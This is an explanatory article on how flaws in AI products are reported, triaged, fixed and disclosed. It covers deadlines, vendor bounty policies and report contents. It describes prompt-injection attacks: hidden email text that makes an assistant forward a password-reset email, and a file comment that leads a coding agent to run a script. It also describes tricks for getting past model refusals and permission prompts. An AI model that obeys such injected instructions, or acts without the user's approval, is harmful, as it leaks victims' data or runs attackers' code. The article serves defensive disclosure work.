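# Disclosure timelines and vendor responsiveness for vulnerabilities in commercial AI products

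## How security flaws are reported, fixed and made public

A vulnerability is a flaw in a product that lets someone break a security boundary, for example by reading another person's data or running commands without permission. Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling others about such a flaw, usually the vendor (the company or project that makes the product) first and the public later. People outside the vendor find many vulnerabilities. Some work for security firms or universities and others search in their spare time, but only the vendor can change the product. Most of the rules and disputes in this field concern how long the finder should keep a flaw secret while the vendor fixes it.

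These rules developed around operating systems, browsers and web servers. Finders and vendors now also apply them to AI products, such as coding agents and office assistants. Many of these products are AI agents, in which a language model calls tools, for example to read files, browse the web or run commands.

### One flaw, from discovery to publication

Suppose a company sells an AI email assistant that summarises new mail, searches the mailbox and sends replies. The language model runs on the company's servers, and an add-in on each customer's computer carries out the model's commands. A researcher sends an email to her own test account. Halfway down, in white text on a white background, she has included an instruction for whoever processes the message to find the latest password-reset email and forward it to an outside address. She then asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail. It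 gives her the summary and also forwards the password-reset email.

This attack is called prompt injection. An AI product follows instructions contained in text that it was only supposed to process as data. The attack works because a language model receives the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request and the body of every email as one run of text, and produces whatever continuation its training has made likely. Developers can mark where an email begins and ends and train the model to disregard instructions inside it, which makes the attack fail more often but does not rule it out. An ordinary mail program is not vulnerable to an email that says "forward this", because it only displays the words. Prompt injection also differs from a jailbreak, in which users deliberately get a model to break its own content rules. The user of the email assistant asked only for a summary and did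 not intend for a stranger to receive the password-reset email.

Before testing, the researcher checked that the vendor offers safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. She now sends the vendor's security address a report with the text of the email, the steps she took and the assistant's actions. She adds that she will publish in 90 days. This is the disclosure deadline, which finders usually count from the first report. Reporting a flaw privately and publishing it once the vendor has had time to fix it is called coordinated disclosure, though some people still call it responsible disclosure.

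On day 2 someone at the vendor confirms that the report has arrived. The reply commits the vendor to very little, but the researcher now knows that a person has her report. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the NSA and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, suggests two to three business days for this step.

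The next step is triage, the vendor's first assessment of whether a report is real, how serious it is and who will fix it. Triage takes skill because reports vary in quality. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* warns that some leave out what an engineer needs to reproduce the problem and others describe flaws the vendor already knows about. (CERT/CC is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long passed reports between finders and vendors.) By day 9 an engineer has reproduced the attack and rated it serious, because an attacker needs only the victim's email address. The vendor runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid vulnerability reports, and tells the researcher how much she will receive. It also reserves a CVE, a public identifier for a single vulnerability, which only authorised bodies can issue.

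The developers decide that the add-in should ask the user before it sends mail to any outside address. They give the researcher a test version, and she finds that the assistant can still leak the same text in a calendar invitation. They close that route as well. CISA recommends this kind of check by the finder, which in this invented case caught a leak that remained after the first fix stopped the reported attack.

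The vendor releases the corrected add-in on day 41, so the fix window, the time from the report to an available fix, is 41 days. At the same time, it publishes a security advisory, a public notice of the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. Willis (2020), writing for Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, pointed out that users gain security only when they install the fix. Some customers update that evening, but one large firm holds every update for its monthly maintenance day. The time between a fix becoming available and users installing it is the patch gap. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerabilities, argues in Luta Security's *AI Vulnerability Coordination at Vulnapalooza* that the bottlenecks are writing and installing fixes, and that finding flaws was never the hardest part of the work.

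On day 90 the researcher publishes her full account, including the hidden text. Her silence since day 41 gave slower customers some time, though perhaps less than it seems, because attackers study fixes to learn what was wrong. According to Google Project Zero (2019), they quickly work out the full details even when both the vendor and the finder withhold them.

### Who gains and who loses by delay

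Suppose instead that the vendor asks on day 30 for two extra months. The delay gives its engineers time to test the fix properly and finish other work first, and it puts off the bad press. But most of the risk falls on its customers, who do not know about it.

Whether delay harms customers depends on whether an attacker already knows of the flaw, which neither the vendor nor the researcher can know. If nobody else has found it, customers lose nothing by waiting and may get a better fix. If an attacker has, every extra day leaves customers exposed, and they cannot protect themselves by switching the assistant off, because nobody has told them about the flaw. The case for haste therefore rests on rediscovery, in which someone else independently finds a flaw that has been reported but not yet published. Google Project Zero says it cannot know how often attackers already have the bugs it reports,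 only that it happens regularly enough to shape its policy. The team studies browsers, phones and operating systems, which attract well-funded attackers, so its experience may be a poor guide to an email assistant.

Delaying disclosure helps attackers who already know about a flaw, but publishing the details early, especially before a fix is available, helps attackers who did not know about it.

If a researcher waits to publish, someone else may publish first and take the credit. If she publishes early, the vendor may be slower to cooperate with her next time, and under many bounty programmes she would lose her payment. She can hand part of the work to a coordinator, a third party such as CERT/CC that helps finders and vendors reach each other. CERT/CC's *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator* lists the usual reasons, which are that the finder is a novice, the finder lacks time to follow the case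 through, the flaw affects many vendors at once, or there is a dispute. Coordinators have limited capacity and must choose their cases. Secrets shared by many parties tend to leak, so coordinators also have reason to avoid long delays, and CERT/CC advises shorter periods of secrecy for larger cases. CISA also coordinates disclosures, and under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* the agency, the vendor and the finder aim to publish at the same time.

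### Publishing at once, never, or after a deadline

Many researchers rejected coordinated disclosure. Locksmiths had already argued in the nineteenth century about whether to reveal the weaknesses of locks to the public.

Full disclosure means publishing everything about a flaw as early as possible, often with working attack code and sometimes without warning the vendor. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* reports its supporters' view that customers deserve to know how bad a flaw is, so that they can defend themselves, demand a fix or buy something else. Publication also lets other researchers check the reported flaw. But in the example, customers and attackers would learn of the hidden-text trick at the same time, and for 41 days the customers' only defence would be to stop using the assistant.

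At the other extreme, nobody publishes anything. Some vendors prefer this and enforce it with non-disclosure agreements, and some finders hope that a flaw nobody mentions will stay unknown. Criminals and companies that sell attack tools keep quiet so that the flaws stay usable in attacks. In a milder version, the vendor tells only its own customers, which is hard to do when a product has millions of them. CERT/CC notes that evidence on how well secrecy works is scarce because the flaws stay hidden.

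A deadline is a compromise between the two, and written deadlines date from about the turn of the century. Researchers were posting flaws to Bugtraq, a public mailing list, and vendors complained that they had no chance to respond first. In response, the pseudonymous security consultant rain forest puppy (2000) published *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*, promising to follow its rules and inviting others to copy them. The first version allowed two days for initial contact and five more before publication. After more than 400 suggestions, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (rain forest puppy, 2000) gave the vendor five working days to reply. Automatic replies did not count. The vendor then had to send news at least every five working days, and a finder who heard nothing could publish.

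The five-day deadline applied only to the vendor's reply, and the policy penalized vendors for not responding. A vendor that stayed in contact could expect as much time as the repair reasonably needed, and the finder judged whether the work was taking too long.

CERT/CC (2000) went further in the same month, announcing that from 9 October it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed, except in unusual cases. It would not distribute attack code. It considered 45 days already a tough deadline for a large organisation and saw no benefit in a shorter one. It chose to publish unfixed flaws because researchers who saw no responsible way to publish often felt forced to go public themselves to make vendors act.

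Many vendors wanted a gentler practice than full disclosure. In a 2001 essay, Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, attacked full disclosure as "information anarchy", and the term "responsible disclosure" grew out of that essay. Microsoft later preferred the word "coordinated" to "responsible". Under this practice, the vendor chose the publication date. Google's researchers worked that way for more than a decade, and Google Project Zero found that many fixes took over six months and some never came.

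Google founded Project Zero in July 2014. In the launch post, Evans (2014) promised that the team would report bugs only to the vendor, work with vendors on fixes "in a reasonable time" and keep a public database showing how long each vendor had taken. In practice, the team gave vendors 90 days. On 30 September 2014 it reported a flaw in Windows 8.1 that let an ordinary user gain administrator rights. Microsoft had not fixed it 90 days later, and on 29 December Project Zero published the details.

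Google (2015) described 90 days as a middle course between CERT/CC's 45 and the 120 of the Zero Day Initiative, another disclosure programme. Vendors had by then fixed 154 of Project Zero's bugs, 85% of them within the deadline. Among the 73 bugs both filed and fixed since 1 October 2014, the share was 95%. Both figures somewhat favour the policy because they leave out bugs that were still unfixed. The second could include a bug filed in October or later only if its vendor had fixed it by February 2015. Even so, most of these fixes arrived within three months, which compares well with a record in which many took more than six. Project Zero still gives vendors 90 days, but in November 2026 it announced that it would shorten the deadline in steps from February 2027, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports.

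### What is different about AI agents

When critics say that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, Google Project Zero usually answers that its reports typically describe one link in a chain of flaws, and that an attacker able to build the rest of the chain could probably have managed without the report. This argument fits phones and browsers but fits the email assistant poorly, because there the published sentence is the whole attack and anyone who can copy text into an email can use it. Project Zero itself says that attackers who reuse published work wait for flaws that need little further development.

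AI agents also behave differently from one run to the next. Most products choose each word partly at random from the likely options, and the other emails around the planted one change daily, so an attack may succeed only some of the time. If the hidden text works in one try out of ten and the tries are independent, the chance that *n* tries all fail is 0.9 to the power *n*. An engineer who tests the report ten times therefore has about a 35% chance of seeing nothing and closing it as unproven. It takes 29 tries to bring that chance below 5%. An attacker who sent the message to a thousand mailboxes would still succeed in about a hundred. CERT/CC lists disagreement over whether a behaviour is reproducible among the common causes of disputes between finders and vendors, and for AI agents both sides can be honestly reporting what they saw. For the same reason, a handful of failed attacks after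 a fix is weak evidence that the fix works.

The last difference is where the product runs. An add-in sits on the customer's computer, but the model and its standing instructions sit on the vendor's servers, and many AI products run entirely there. CERT/CC observes that a cloud provider can be both the vendor and the deployer, the party that puts a fix into service. Such a vendor can fix a flaw for every customer in an afternoon, with no patch gap, or turn off the dangerous feature while it works on a repair. But outsiders see less, because they have no version number to check and no old copy to compare with the new one. A vendor may also unintentionally remove a flaw or bring one back when it swaps in a newer model.

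A vendor can also fix a flaw on its server and tell nobody. CISA asks vendors not to make such silent fixes. Customers still need to know about the flaw after the repair, because someone may already have used the hidden text, and customers whose password-reset emails went to a stranger need to change their passwords. The usual argument against silent fixes is that customers are less likely to install an update when they do not know what it repairs. That argument does not apply to a server fix, because customers have nothing to install.

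## Deciding whether a fault in an AI product is a vulnerability

In the email assistant example, the vendor agreed that the leak was a flaw. People who report faults in AI products often get a different answer, such as that models make mistakes, that the user allowed the action, or that the vendor already knew. The finder therefore has to judge whether the fault is a vulnerability before reporting it, and the vendor makes the same judgement during triage. That judgement affects who handles the report and whether anyone pays for it. It also affects the deadline, because setting one assumes that the vendor can repair something by then.

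### Five kinds of fault

The simplest kind of vulnerability is a breached security boundary, where someone gets past the product's access rules. If a bug in an email assistant's search let one customer read another's mailbox, the language model would not be involved, and the vendor would treat the bug like any other web flaw.

Prompt injection also breaks access rules when it makes a model leak data or take an action that the attacker has no right to. For example, someone who plants hidden text can obtain a victim's password-reset email because the assistant acts with the victim's access rights. An injection that only makes the assistant's summary rhyme shows that a stranger can steer the model, but it doesn't give the stranger anything the access rules forbid.

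In a jailbreak, the attacker and the user are the same person. Harmful output is abusive or dangerous content, whether or not anyone tried to produce it. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a meeting that nobody arranged. These faults can do serious damage, but they usually don't give anyone unauthorized access.

The categories overlap. People use jailbreaks to get harmful output, and an attacker can use injected text to plant a false statement in a summary. It is therefore more useful for a finder to describe what the attacker obtained than to name the technique, and vendors' published rules are a practical reason to do so.

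### What vendors' policies accept

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, compared AI vendors' rules for reporting flaws. They took 264 companies from nine lists of AI products kept by Gartner, a market research firm, after merging duplicates. They looked for each company's rules on bounty platforms, through search engines, on its own site and in security.txt, a standard file that tells visitors how to report flaws. They found 168 policies, of which 48 mentioned AI.

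From those 48 policies they extracted 422 passages about AI and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently coded the same 100 passages. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.816, where 1 is complete agreement. The first author coded the rest alone. The table gives their counts for seven types of fault. Model extraction means copying a model by querying it.

| Type of fault named in the policy | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
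|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's summary gives 17% for hallucination, while its body gives 14%. The 14% matches one acceptance in seven mentions, and the 17% may come from dividing that acceptance by the six exclusions.

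These shares cover only policies that name the fault. Ten of the 14 policies that mention prompt injection accept it, or 71%, but those ten come from fewer than 4% of the 264 vendors. One more exclusion would have lowered the share to 67%, so the ranking is more informative than the exact figures. Vendors accepted 91% of the faults that their policies defined by the security goal at stake, such as keeping one customer's data from another. They were much less willing to accept a fault named after a technique or a kind of bad text. Someone who finds a prompt injection that leaks mail should therefore report unauthorised access to a mailbox and explain that the injection was the means.

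Piao and colleagues also sorted all 264 vendors into three profiles. The 46 proactive vendors (17%) say how they treat AI faults. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain what they want. Another 29, among them Amazon and Apple, add AI products or AI faults to their ordinary lists, and eight send AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel. The 115 silent vendors (44%) accept security reports but have not updated their rules for AI. Of the 103 restrictive vendors (39%), seven refuse AI reports, and the researchers could find no reporting channel for the other 96.

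Vendors may fix AI flaws that their policies do not mention. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, does not mention AI faults in its policy, but it has patched an injection that let attackers run code. The profiles also go out of date quickly. The study's record of policy changes ends in August 2025, when OpenAI and GitHub were both in the group with separate, unpaid channels. OpenAI (2026) has since opened a public programme that pays for some attacks on its agents, and GitHub now lists the conditions under which a prompt injection in its Copilot coding assistant earns a reward.

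### Why vendors turn reports away

Among the vendors that explained their exclusions, eight said the faults had too little demonstrable impact and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said they could not reproduce such faults reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch them. Meta excluded faults that it could not reproduce consistently, and OpenAI wrote that model safety issues are not bugs it can fix directly.

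Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, from 2024, gives the fullest explanation of why jailbreaks are hard to handle in a bounty program. They usually affect only the user's own session, so Google finds it hard to judge the harm. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it cannot easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which makes it hard to run the bounty fairly. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks, so it may be impossible to fix them all. Neither of the last two problems implies that jailbreaks are harmless, and Google acknowledged in the same post that they do real damage.

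"Expected behaviour" is a harder reason to assess. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguishes a security flaw, which needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which comes with a useful feature and needs limits. Its example is a social app that lets people import their contacts to see which friends have joined. Customers want the feature, but without a quota a spammer could use it to build a huge database. The reasoning suits that case because customers know what the feature does and the harm comes from volume, but it does not suit an email assistant that follows instructions from strangers. The vendor's engineers may well have expected that behaviour because they know how models work, but customers never agreed to it.

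A vendor that calls something a "known issue" means that it already has the report. Google does not reward issues it knows about. Under its *Copilot Bounty Program*, Microsoft generally does not pay for whole categories of flaw while it investigates a broad remedy. Anthropic told researchers in May 2026 that it was working on a general fix for ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, and would probably close new reports as duplicates. This is sensible, since a vendor gains little by paying many people for reporting the same fault. But the vendor has admitted that the fault exists, and an attacker can use it as easily as a new one.

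Google used both labels for faults in Antigravity, an AI coding editor it released in November 2025. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, quoted a finder whose report Google had flagged as intended behaviour. He also noted that Google listed data theft and code execution through injected text as known issues, which made them ineligible for its rewards. Google said it was working on fixes, and customers who found the list could at least learn of the danger.

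Vendors also differ on whether their bounties cover flaws that they address with a warning instead of a change to the product. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation, while Microsoft excluded such flaws from its 2026 bounty event for Microsoft 365 Copilot. A fault can be a vulnerability even if it falls outside a bounty's scope. A finder whose report is refused can still ask whether the vendor will repair the fault.

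### Whether private reports of prompt injection mislead users

In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, published on his blog mbgsec in April 2025, the security researcher Michael Bargury argued that vendors mislead users by asking researchers to report successful prompt injections privately, like software flaws. A vendor can block the reported prompt, but someone will find another that works, often on the same day. If the vendor then calls the problem fixed, customers relax although their risk has hardly changed.

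Bargury traces the risk to a design choice, because every ability a vendor gives an agent is also available to an attacker who takes control of it. He thinks customers can weigh that trade-off only if they see vivid examples. He would therefore treat injections like malware, which researchers share publicly as soon as they can instead of reporting privately to Microsoft or Apple. He would keep private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture.

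Experience with models supports his premise. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, showed in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* that Google's Gemini models follow instructions written in invisible characters. He had first reported this when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, but Google had not changed the models' behaviour, so its Antigravity IDE inherited the weakness.

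But a vendor can change the product around the model. Pillar Security found that injected text could lead Antigravity to run an attacker's code even in its most restrictive mode, CyberScoop reported. *Google fixes critical prompt injection flaw in “Antigravity”*, from Azerbaijan's government CERT, attributes the flaw to the agent's permission to create files and a file-search tool that did not check its input properly. Google has patched the flaw. Once the tool checks its input, rewording the hidden text does not reopen that route, because the check does not depend on how the model interprets the text.

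GMO Flatt Security found a similar weakness in a workflow that runs Claude Code on GitHub projects. An attacker could bypass the permission check and feed text to a workflow meant only for trusted input. The flaw was in ordinary access control, and the firm reports that mitigations are now in place. In a third case, the security firm Varonis found that a single click on a malicious link could make Microsoft Copilot leak a user's data. The attack exploited how Copilot handled text in web addresses, and Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, according to BeyondMachines.

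Attackers can word their instructions in unlimited ways, but developers can check every tool on an agent's finite list. They may still miss one, as the email assistant's vendor did with calendar invitations. Some tools also have to stay available. An assistant whose job is to write to outside addresses can at best ask the user each time, and people who see many such requests may start approving them without reading. None of the three repairs made a model harder to fool, so an attacker who finds another unguarded tool can attack again.

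Bargury's objection is therefore sound when a report contains only a prompt that works and the vendor only blocks that prompt. In the three cases above, the finders exposed faults in the product, and his exception for architecture covers those. His comparison with malware is less convincing. Researchers usually share a malicious file's hash, a short fingerprint that lets others recognise the file without having a copy. A hash of a prompt would be useless because changing one word changes the hash, and publishing the prompt itself lets attackers use it. If the vendor can close the route, customers are better off when the finder first reports privately where the text entered, which tool acted on it and which check was missing. OpenAI applies a similar test to flaws outside its listed categories, which it may reward if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation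 steps".

### Three examples

#### A jailbreak in the user's own session

An employee who persuades the office AI assistant to write an obscene poem and explain how to pick a lock, both of which it normally refuses, has not found a vulnerability. Nobody else's data or account is involved, and she could have got the lock-picking advice elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties, and Microsoft's Copilot bounty programme generally does not pay for prompt injections that affect only the person who carries them out.

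A trick that makes an AI product produce dangerous text is a vulnerability if it also shows the user another customer's files or lets her use a tool that her account should not have. More dangerous text makes the report more urgent but does not by itself make the trick a vulnerability. Microsoft's guidelines for AI systems list content problems separately from vulnerabilities and give them no severity rating. Microsoft still takes reports of some, including help with biological or chemical weapons that goes beyond readily available information. Anthropic has a separate email address for jailbreaks, and OpenAI runs private bounty campaigns on particular harms such as biological risk.

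#### A hidden instruction that leaks a mailbox

If an email assistant reads a stranger's message and forwards private mail to the stranger, the fault is a vulnerability, because the attacker has obtained another person's data and the victim approved only a summary. Microsoft rates a prompt injection that leaks another user's data as Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and Important if the victim must click at least once. The fault would be Critical if the assistant summarises mail automatically, but the vendor could argue for Important if the victim has to ask for a summary.

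Press coverage might wrongly discourage someone from reporting a prompt injection that leaks data from a Google product. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that Google's programme excluded prompt injections, although the same article lists leaks of sensitive data as eligible. Google excludes injections that only produce bad content. In *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster for a 2026 security conference, Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo list data theft and rogue actions caused by indirect prompt injection as covered by the programme. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* reports that Google's own examples of qualifying bugs include an injection that summarises a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

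Reliability is a more serious obstacle. OpenAI accepts an attack of this kind only if it works at least half the time. Hidden text that works one time in ten would fail that test, although an attacker can make up for the failures by sending it to many mailboxes. The threshold keeps OpenAI's staff from chasing effects they may never see, but it does not separate safe products from unsafe ones. It is also hard to check with a few tries, because an attack that really works 40% of the time will succeed in at least five out of ten tries more than a third of the time. The finder should report how many attempts she made and how many succeeded.

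#### An agent that runs commands from a file

A developer asks a coding agent to explain a source file written by a stranger. A comment in the file contains an instruction to download and run a script, and the agent follows it. Rehberger built this attack against Antigravity with two different models. The models often refused to run a downloaded script, and he needed several tricks to get past these refusals, which he calls "suggestions, and not a security boundary".

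Whether the fault is a vulnerability depends on what the developer had permitted. If the agent showed her the command and she approved it, GitHub treats the result as her decision and does not pay for the report, which is reasonable if the agent showed her the real command. If the product should have asked and did not, the fault is a vulnerability under GitHub's rules. Anthropic also takes reports of commands that get past its permission prompt. In *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)*, ndevtk (2026) pointed out that Google asks for a report if a command runs while automatic execution is off. The same researcher described how this can happen indirectly, when the agent changes a project's settings file without asking and the editor then runs a program named in that file.

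Anthropic is stricter about a similar trick. Claude Code has a mode that accepts file edits automatically. Anthropic warns that other software on the computer may execute the edited files, and it holds users who choose the mode responsible. This is fair to users who read the warning, but others may not realise that allowing automatic edits can also allow commands to run.

Rehberger reported that Antigravity's default setting let the model decide which commands were safe to run without asking the user. A developer who never opened the settings had not agreed to this, yet if she asked the agent to read a file, the file's author could run programs on her computer. That is a vulnerability, even if the vendor chose the default deliberately and had already listed the issue as known. A finder should therefore record every relevant setting, say whether it was the default, and identify the approval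 that the agent skipped.

### Reporting faults that are not vulnerabilities

A fault that fails these tests may still hurt people. Piao and colleagues matched the vendors they studied to 320 publicly reported AI incidents. They found that 41% of the incidents involved discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incidents came from a database that relies heavily on the press, so newsworthy faults are probably overrepresented. Even so, someone who finds a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice often has nowhere obvious to report it.

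Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, propose a common form for reporting flaws in AI products. They define a flaw as any condition or behaviour that lets someone violate a product's explicit or implicit policies on safety, security or other undesirable effects, and an incident as an event that has already caused harm. They define both hazards and vulnerabilities as conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference they note is that safety engineers use the term "hazard" and security professionals use "vulnerability".

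The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the normal submission and brings up guidance on the proper authorities, because possessing such evidence can itself be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are required, though a reporter can fill in up to 30. The reporter can then download the report or send it at once to several AI companies, coordinators and incident databases, in a format that their software can read. The system stores no copy by default.

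Longpre and colleagues arrived at this design by comparing 12 existing reporting systems. Some required four fields and others as many as 20, and only three allowed anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that AI companies pass reports on to competitors, even when the same jailbreak might work on several companies' models, so the finder has to notify each company separately.

With FLARE-AI, a user whose pharmacy chatbot invented a dangerous dose could report an incident without showing that an attacker was involved. The employee with the jailbreak would answer yes to the question about bad intent and get questions suited to a security report, though vendors that exclude jailbreaks could still close that report. The form makes reports easier to write and deliver but does not oblige anyone to act on them. Because it also makes it easy to notify many recipients, it could add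 to their triage work.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations on FLARE-AI. Some of the security researchers among them tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, which helped to clarify confusing terms and add missing options. The team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster triage.

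## Sending the report and getting an answer

A finder who has identified a vulnerability has to report it to someone who can act on it, but many AI products have no public channel for this. Of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied, 36% had no reporting channel that the researchers could find. The share was 8% among companies that build models and 68% among those that sell platforms for data science and machine learning. The researchers may have overlooked some channels, but they searched at least three places for each vendor, and a less patient finder would probably have missed the same ones.

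### Finding the channel

The quickest place to look for a vendor's reporting instructions is its security.txt file, which sits in a standard folder on its website. Anthropic's file links to its rules for finders and to a report form on HackerOne, a bounty platform. The file expires on 31 December 2026, after which a finder should check that the links still work. In April 2025 OpenAI's file linked to Bugcrowd, a rival platform, and gave an email address and an encryption key for people who preferred to write directly to the company.

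If there is no such file, the finder can search the bounty platforms for the vendor, then check its website for a security page. In the study by Piao and colleagues, 40% of vendors paid for reports, though ten of these ran programmes that only invited researchers could see. Another 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% published an address or form with little explanation.

Many AI tools are open-source projects on GitHub, which has a private reporting feature. Clawd Cursor's *Security Policy*, written for a small agent that operates the user's desktop, describes how to use it. The finder opens the project's Security tab and clicks "Report a vulnerability". This creates a private draft advisory where the finder and maintainers can work on the fix. Ordinary GitHub issues are unsuitable for these reports because everyone can see them.

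A finder who still has no address can ask for one in public, as long as she says nothing about the flaw. Ismael did this on the forum of Cursor, the coding editor, in *Where do I report a vulnerability?* The next poster asked whether he had received an answer, and a later reply pointed them to Cursor's GitHub project.

Vendors change their reporting channels, so old instructions can be wrong. Anthropic has closed the HackerOne programme that took unpaid reports and now sends everyone to its bounty programme. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, took reports by email in January 2025, according to its *Report a Security Vulnerability*. Cognition's *Security* shows that it had switched to HackerOne by May 2026.

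Large vendors also split reports by subject. Anthropic's *Public vulnerability reporting* has a form for jailbreaks that consistently defeat its protections against biological weapons and a separate route for security flaws. Anthropic's two sets of rules for finders give different email addresses for reporting ordinary jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, and even fewer knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC.

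### What the report must contain

An engineer should be able to repeat the attack from the report alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks for the type and severity of the flaw, a summary, the technical details, its location, the steps to reproduce it, proof such as a script or screen recording, the possible impact and any suggested fix. Each report should cover one flaw. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* add the product version, the updates installed, any special configuration, and steps that work on a fresh installation.

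Reports about AI products need more detail than this, because the same model can behave differently depending on where and how people use it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and mode, the user's location (because laws differ), and whether the finder reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most of the 12 reporting systems the researchers compared had a field only for the model's name, or left the rest to free text, so the finder has to volunteer these details.

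The choice of language model can change the result considerably. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of attack on 63 email assistants with six language models. The attack took an average of 1.41 attempts to first succeed with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.40 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. An engineer who tests with a different model than the finder used could easily conclude that the report is exaggerated.

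The number of trials the finder needs to run and report depends on what she wants to show. OpenAI's threshold for certain prompt injections is success in at least half of them. If the hidden text succeeds in 12 of 20 tries, the observed rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the true rate could well be below half. With 60 successes in 100 tries, the interval narrows to about 50% to 69%, and its lower end is just above the threshold.

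These calculations assume that the tries are independent and that nothing else changes between them, so each try should start with a new conversation and the same test mailbox. The report should also give the dates of the tests, since the vendor may replace the model on its server partway through. The researcher in the email assistant example might write that she ran the test 100 times between 3 and 5 March, using version 4.2 of the add-in with its default settings, and that the assistant forwarded the password-reset email in 60 runs without asking her. She should keep the records of the 40 failed runs, which may help the engineers see what stopped the attack.

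Microsoft partly solves the problem of repeating a run by asking people who report flaws in Copilot to include the conversation ID, which identifies a particular chat. Engineers who can look up that chat do not have to reproduce the flaw. In its 2026 event for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft also asked finders how they would have expected the system to behave. This is useful to include in a report to any vendor, because a triager who might otherwise close it as "expected behaviour" then has to explain why the vendor expected something else.

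Vendors limit how much proof a finder may collect. OpenAI tells finders who come across other people's data to stop testing, report at once and delete all copies. The researcher with the email assistant can avoid exposing anyone's data by putting an invented password-reset email in her own test mailbox. But vendors are unlikely to act on a report with no working demonstration. Under its bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic may close theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI tools. Microsoft may suspend people who submit many reports that no human has checked.

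The report should say whether the finder has already told anyone and when she plans to publish. People who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that this information is critical for deciding what to handle first. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms had a field for it.

### What vendors promise in return

Piao and colleagues found that vendors gave a response time in 65% of the policies that mentioned AI and in 31% of those that did not. The times ranged from 90 days to "as soon as possible". Mentioning AI in a policy probably doesn't make a vendor answer faster. Companies with long experience of handling reports tend to write fuller policies, and they are also the ones whose policies now cover AI.

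The table compares four vendors' published commitments. OpenAI's come from its bounty rules as of November 2025 and its policy on assigning CVE identifiers, published that month (OpenAI, 2025).

| Vendor | First reply | Triage result | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Within 3 business days | No set time | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Aims for 3 business days | No set time | After OpenAI's authorisation, which it aims to give within 90 days of the report |
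| Microsoft | Within 1 business day | Typically 2 US business days | Outline after the fix, attack details 30 days later |
| Cognition | Within 48 hours | No set time | After Cognition has resolved the flaw |

Cursor allows itself five business days to acknowledge a report, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies. In the first year of its AI rewards programme, Google received more than 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to change something. That was close to the rate across its other reward programmes, so a finder may get a reply that closes the report without any change.

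Microsoft is the only vendor in the table with a figure for triage, but its two days cover less than triage usually does. In that time Microsoft decides whether to open a case and appoint a case manager, and it works on reproducing the flaw afterwards. Microsoft states in its conduct rules that it aims to communicate in a timely way but does not guarantee any response time. It advises finders who get no reply within one business day to check that their message arrived.

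A finder who disagrees with the answer may have only one chance to contest it. Microsoft, for example, allows one re-review of a decision on severity, eligibility or payment, which the finder must request in writing within 30 days. For an attack that works intermittently, the best new evidence is often a longer series of trials, so it makes sense to run one before requesting the re-review.

### Safe harbour and permission to publish

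A finder who tests someone else's system may be breaking the law, depending on the country and what she does. Safe harbour lowers that risk. Piao and colleagues found safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others, a wider gap than for response times.

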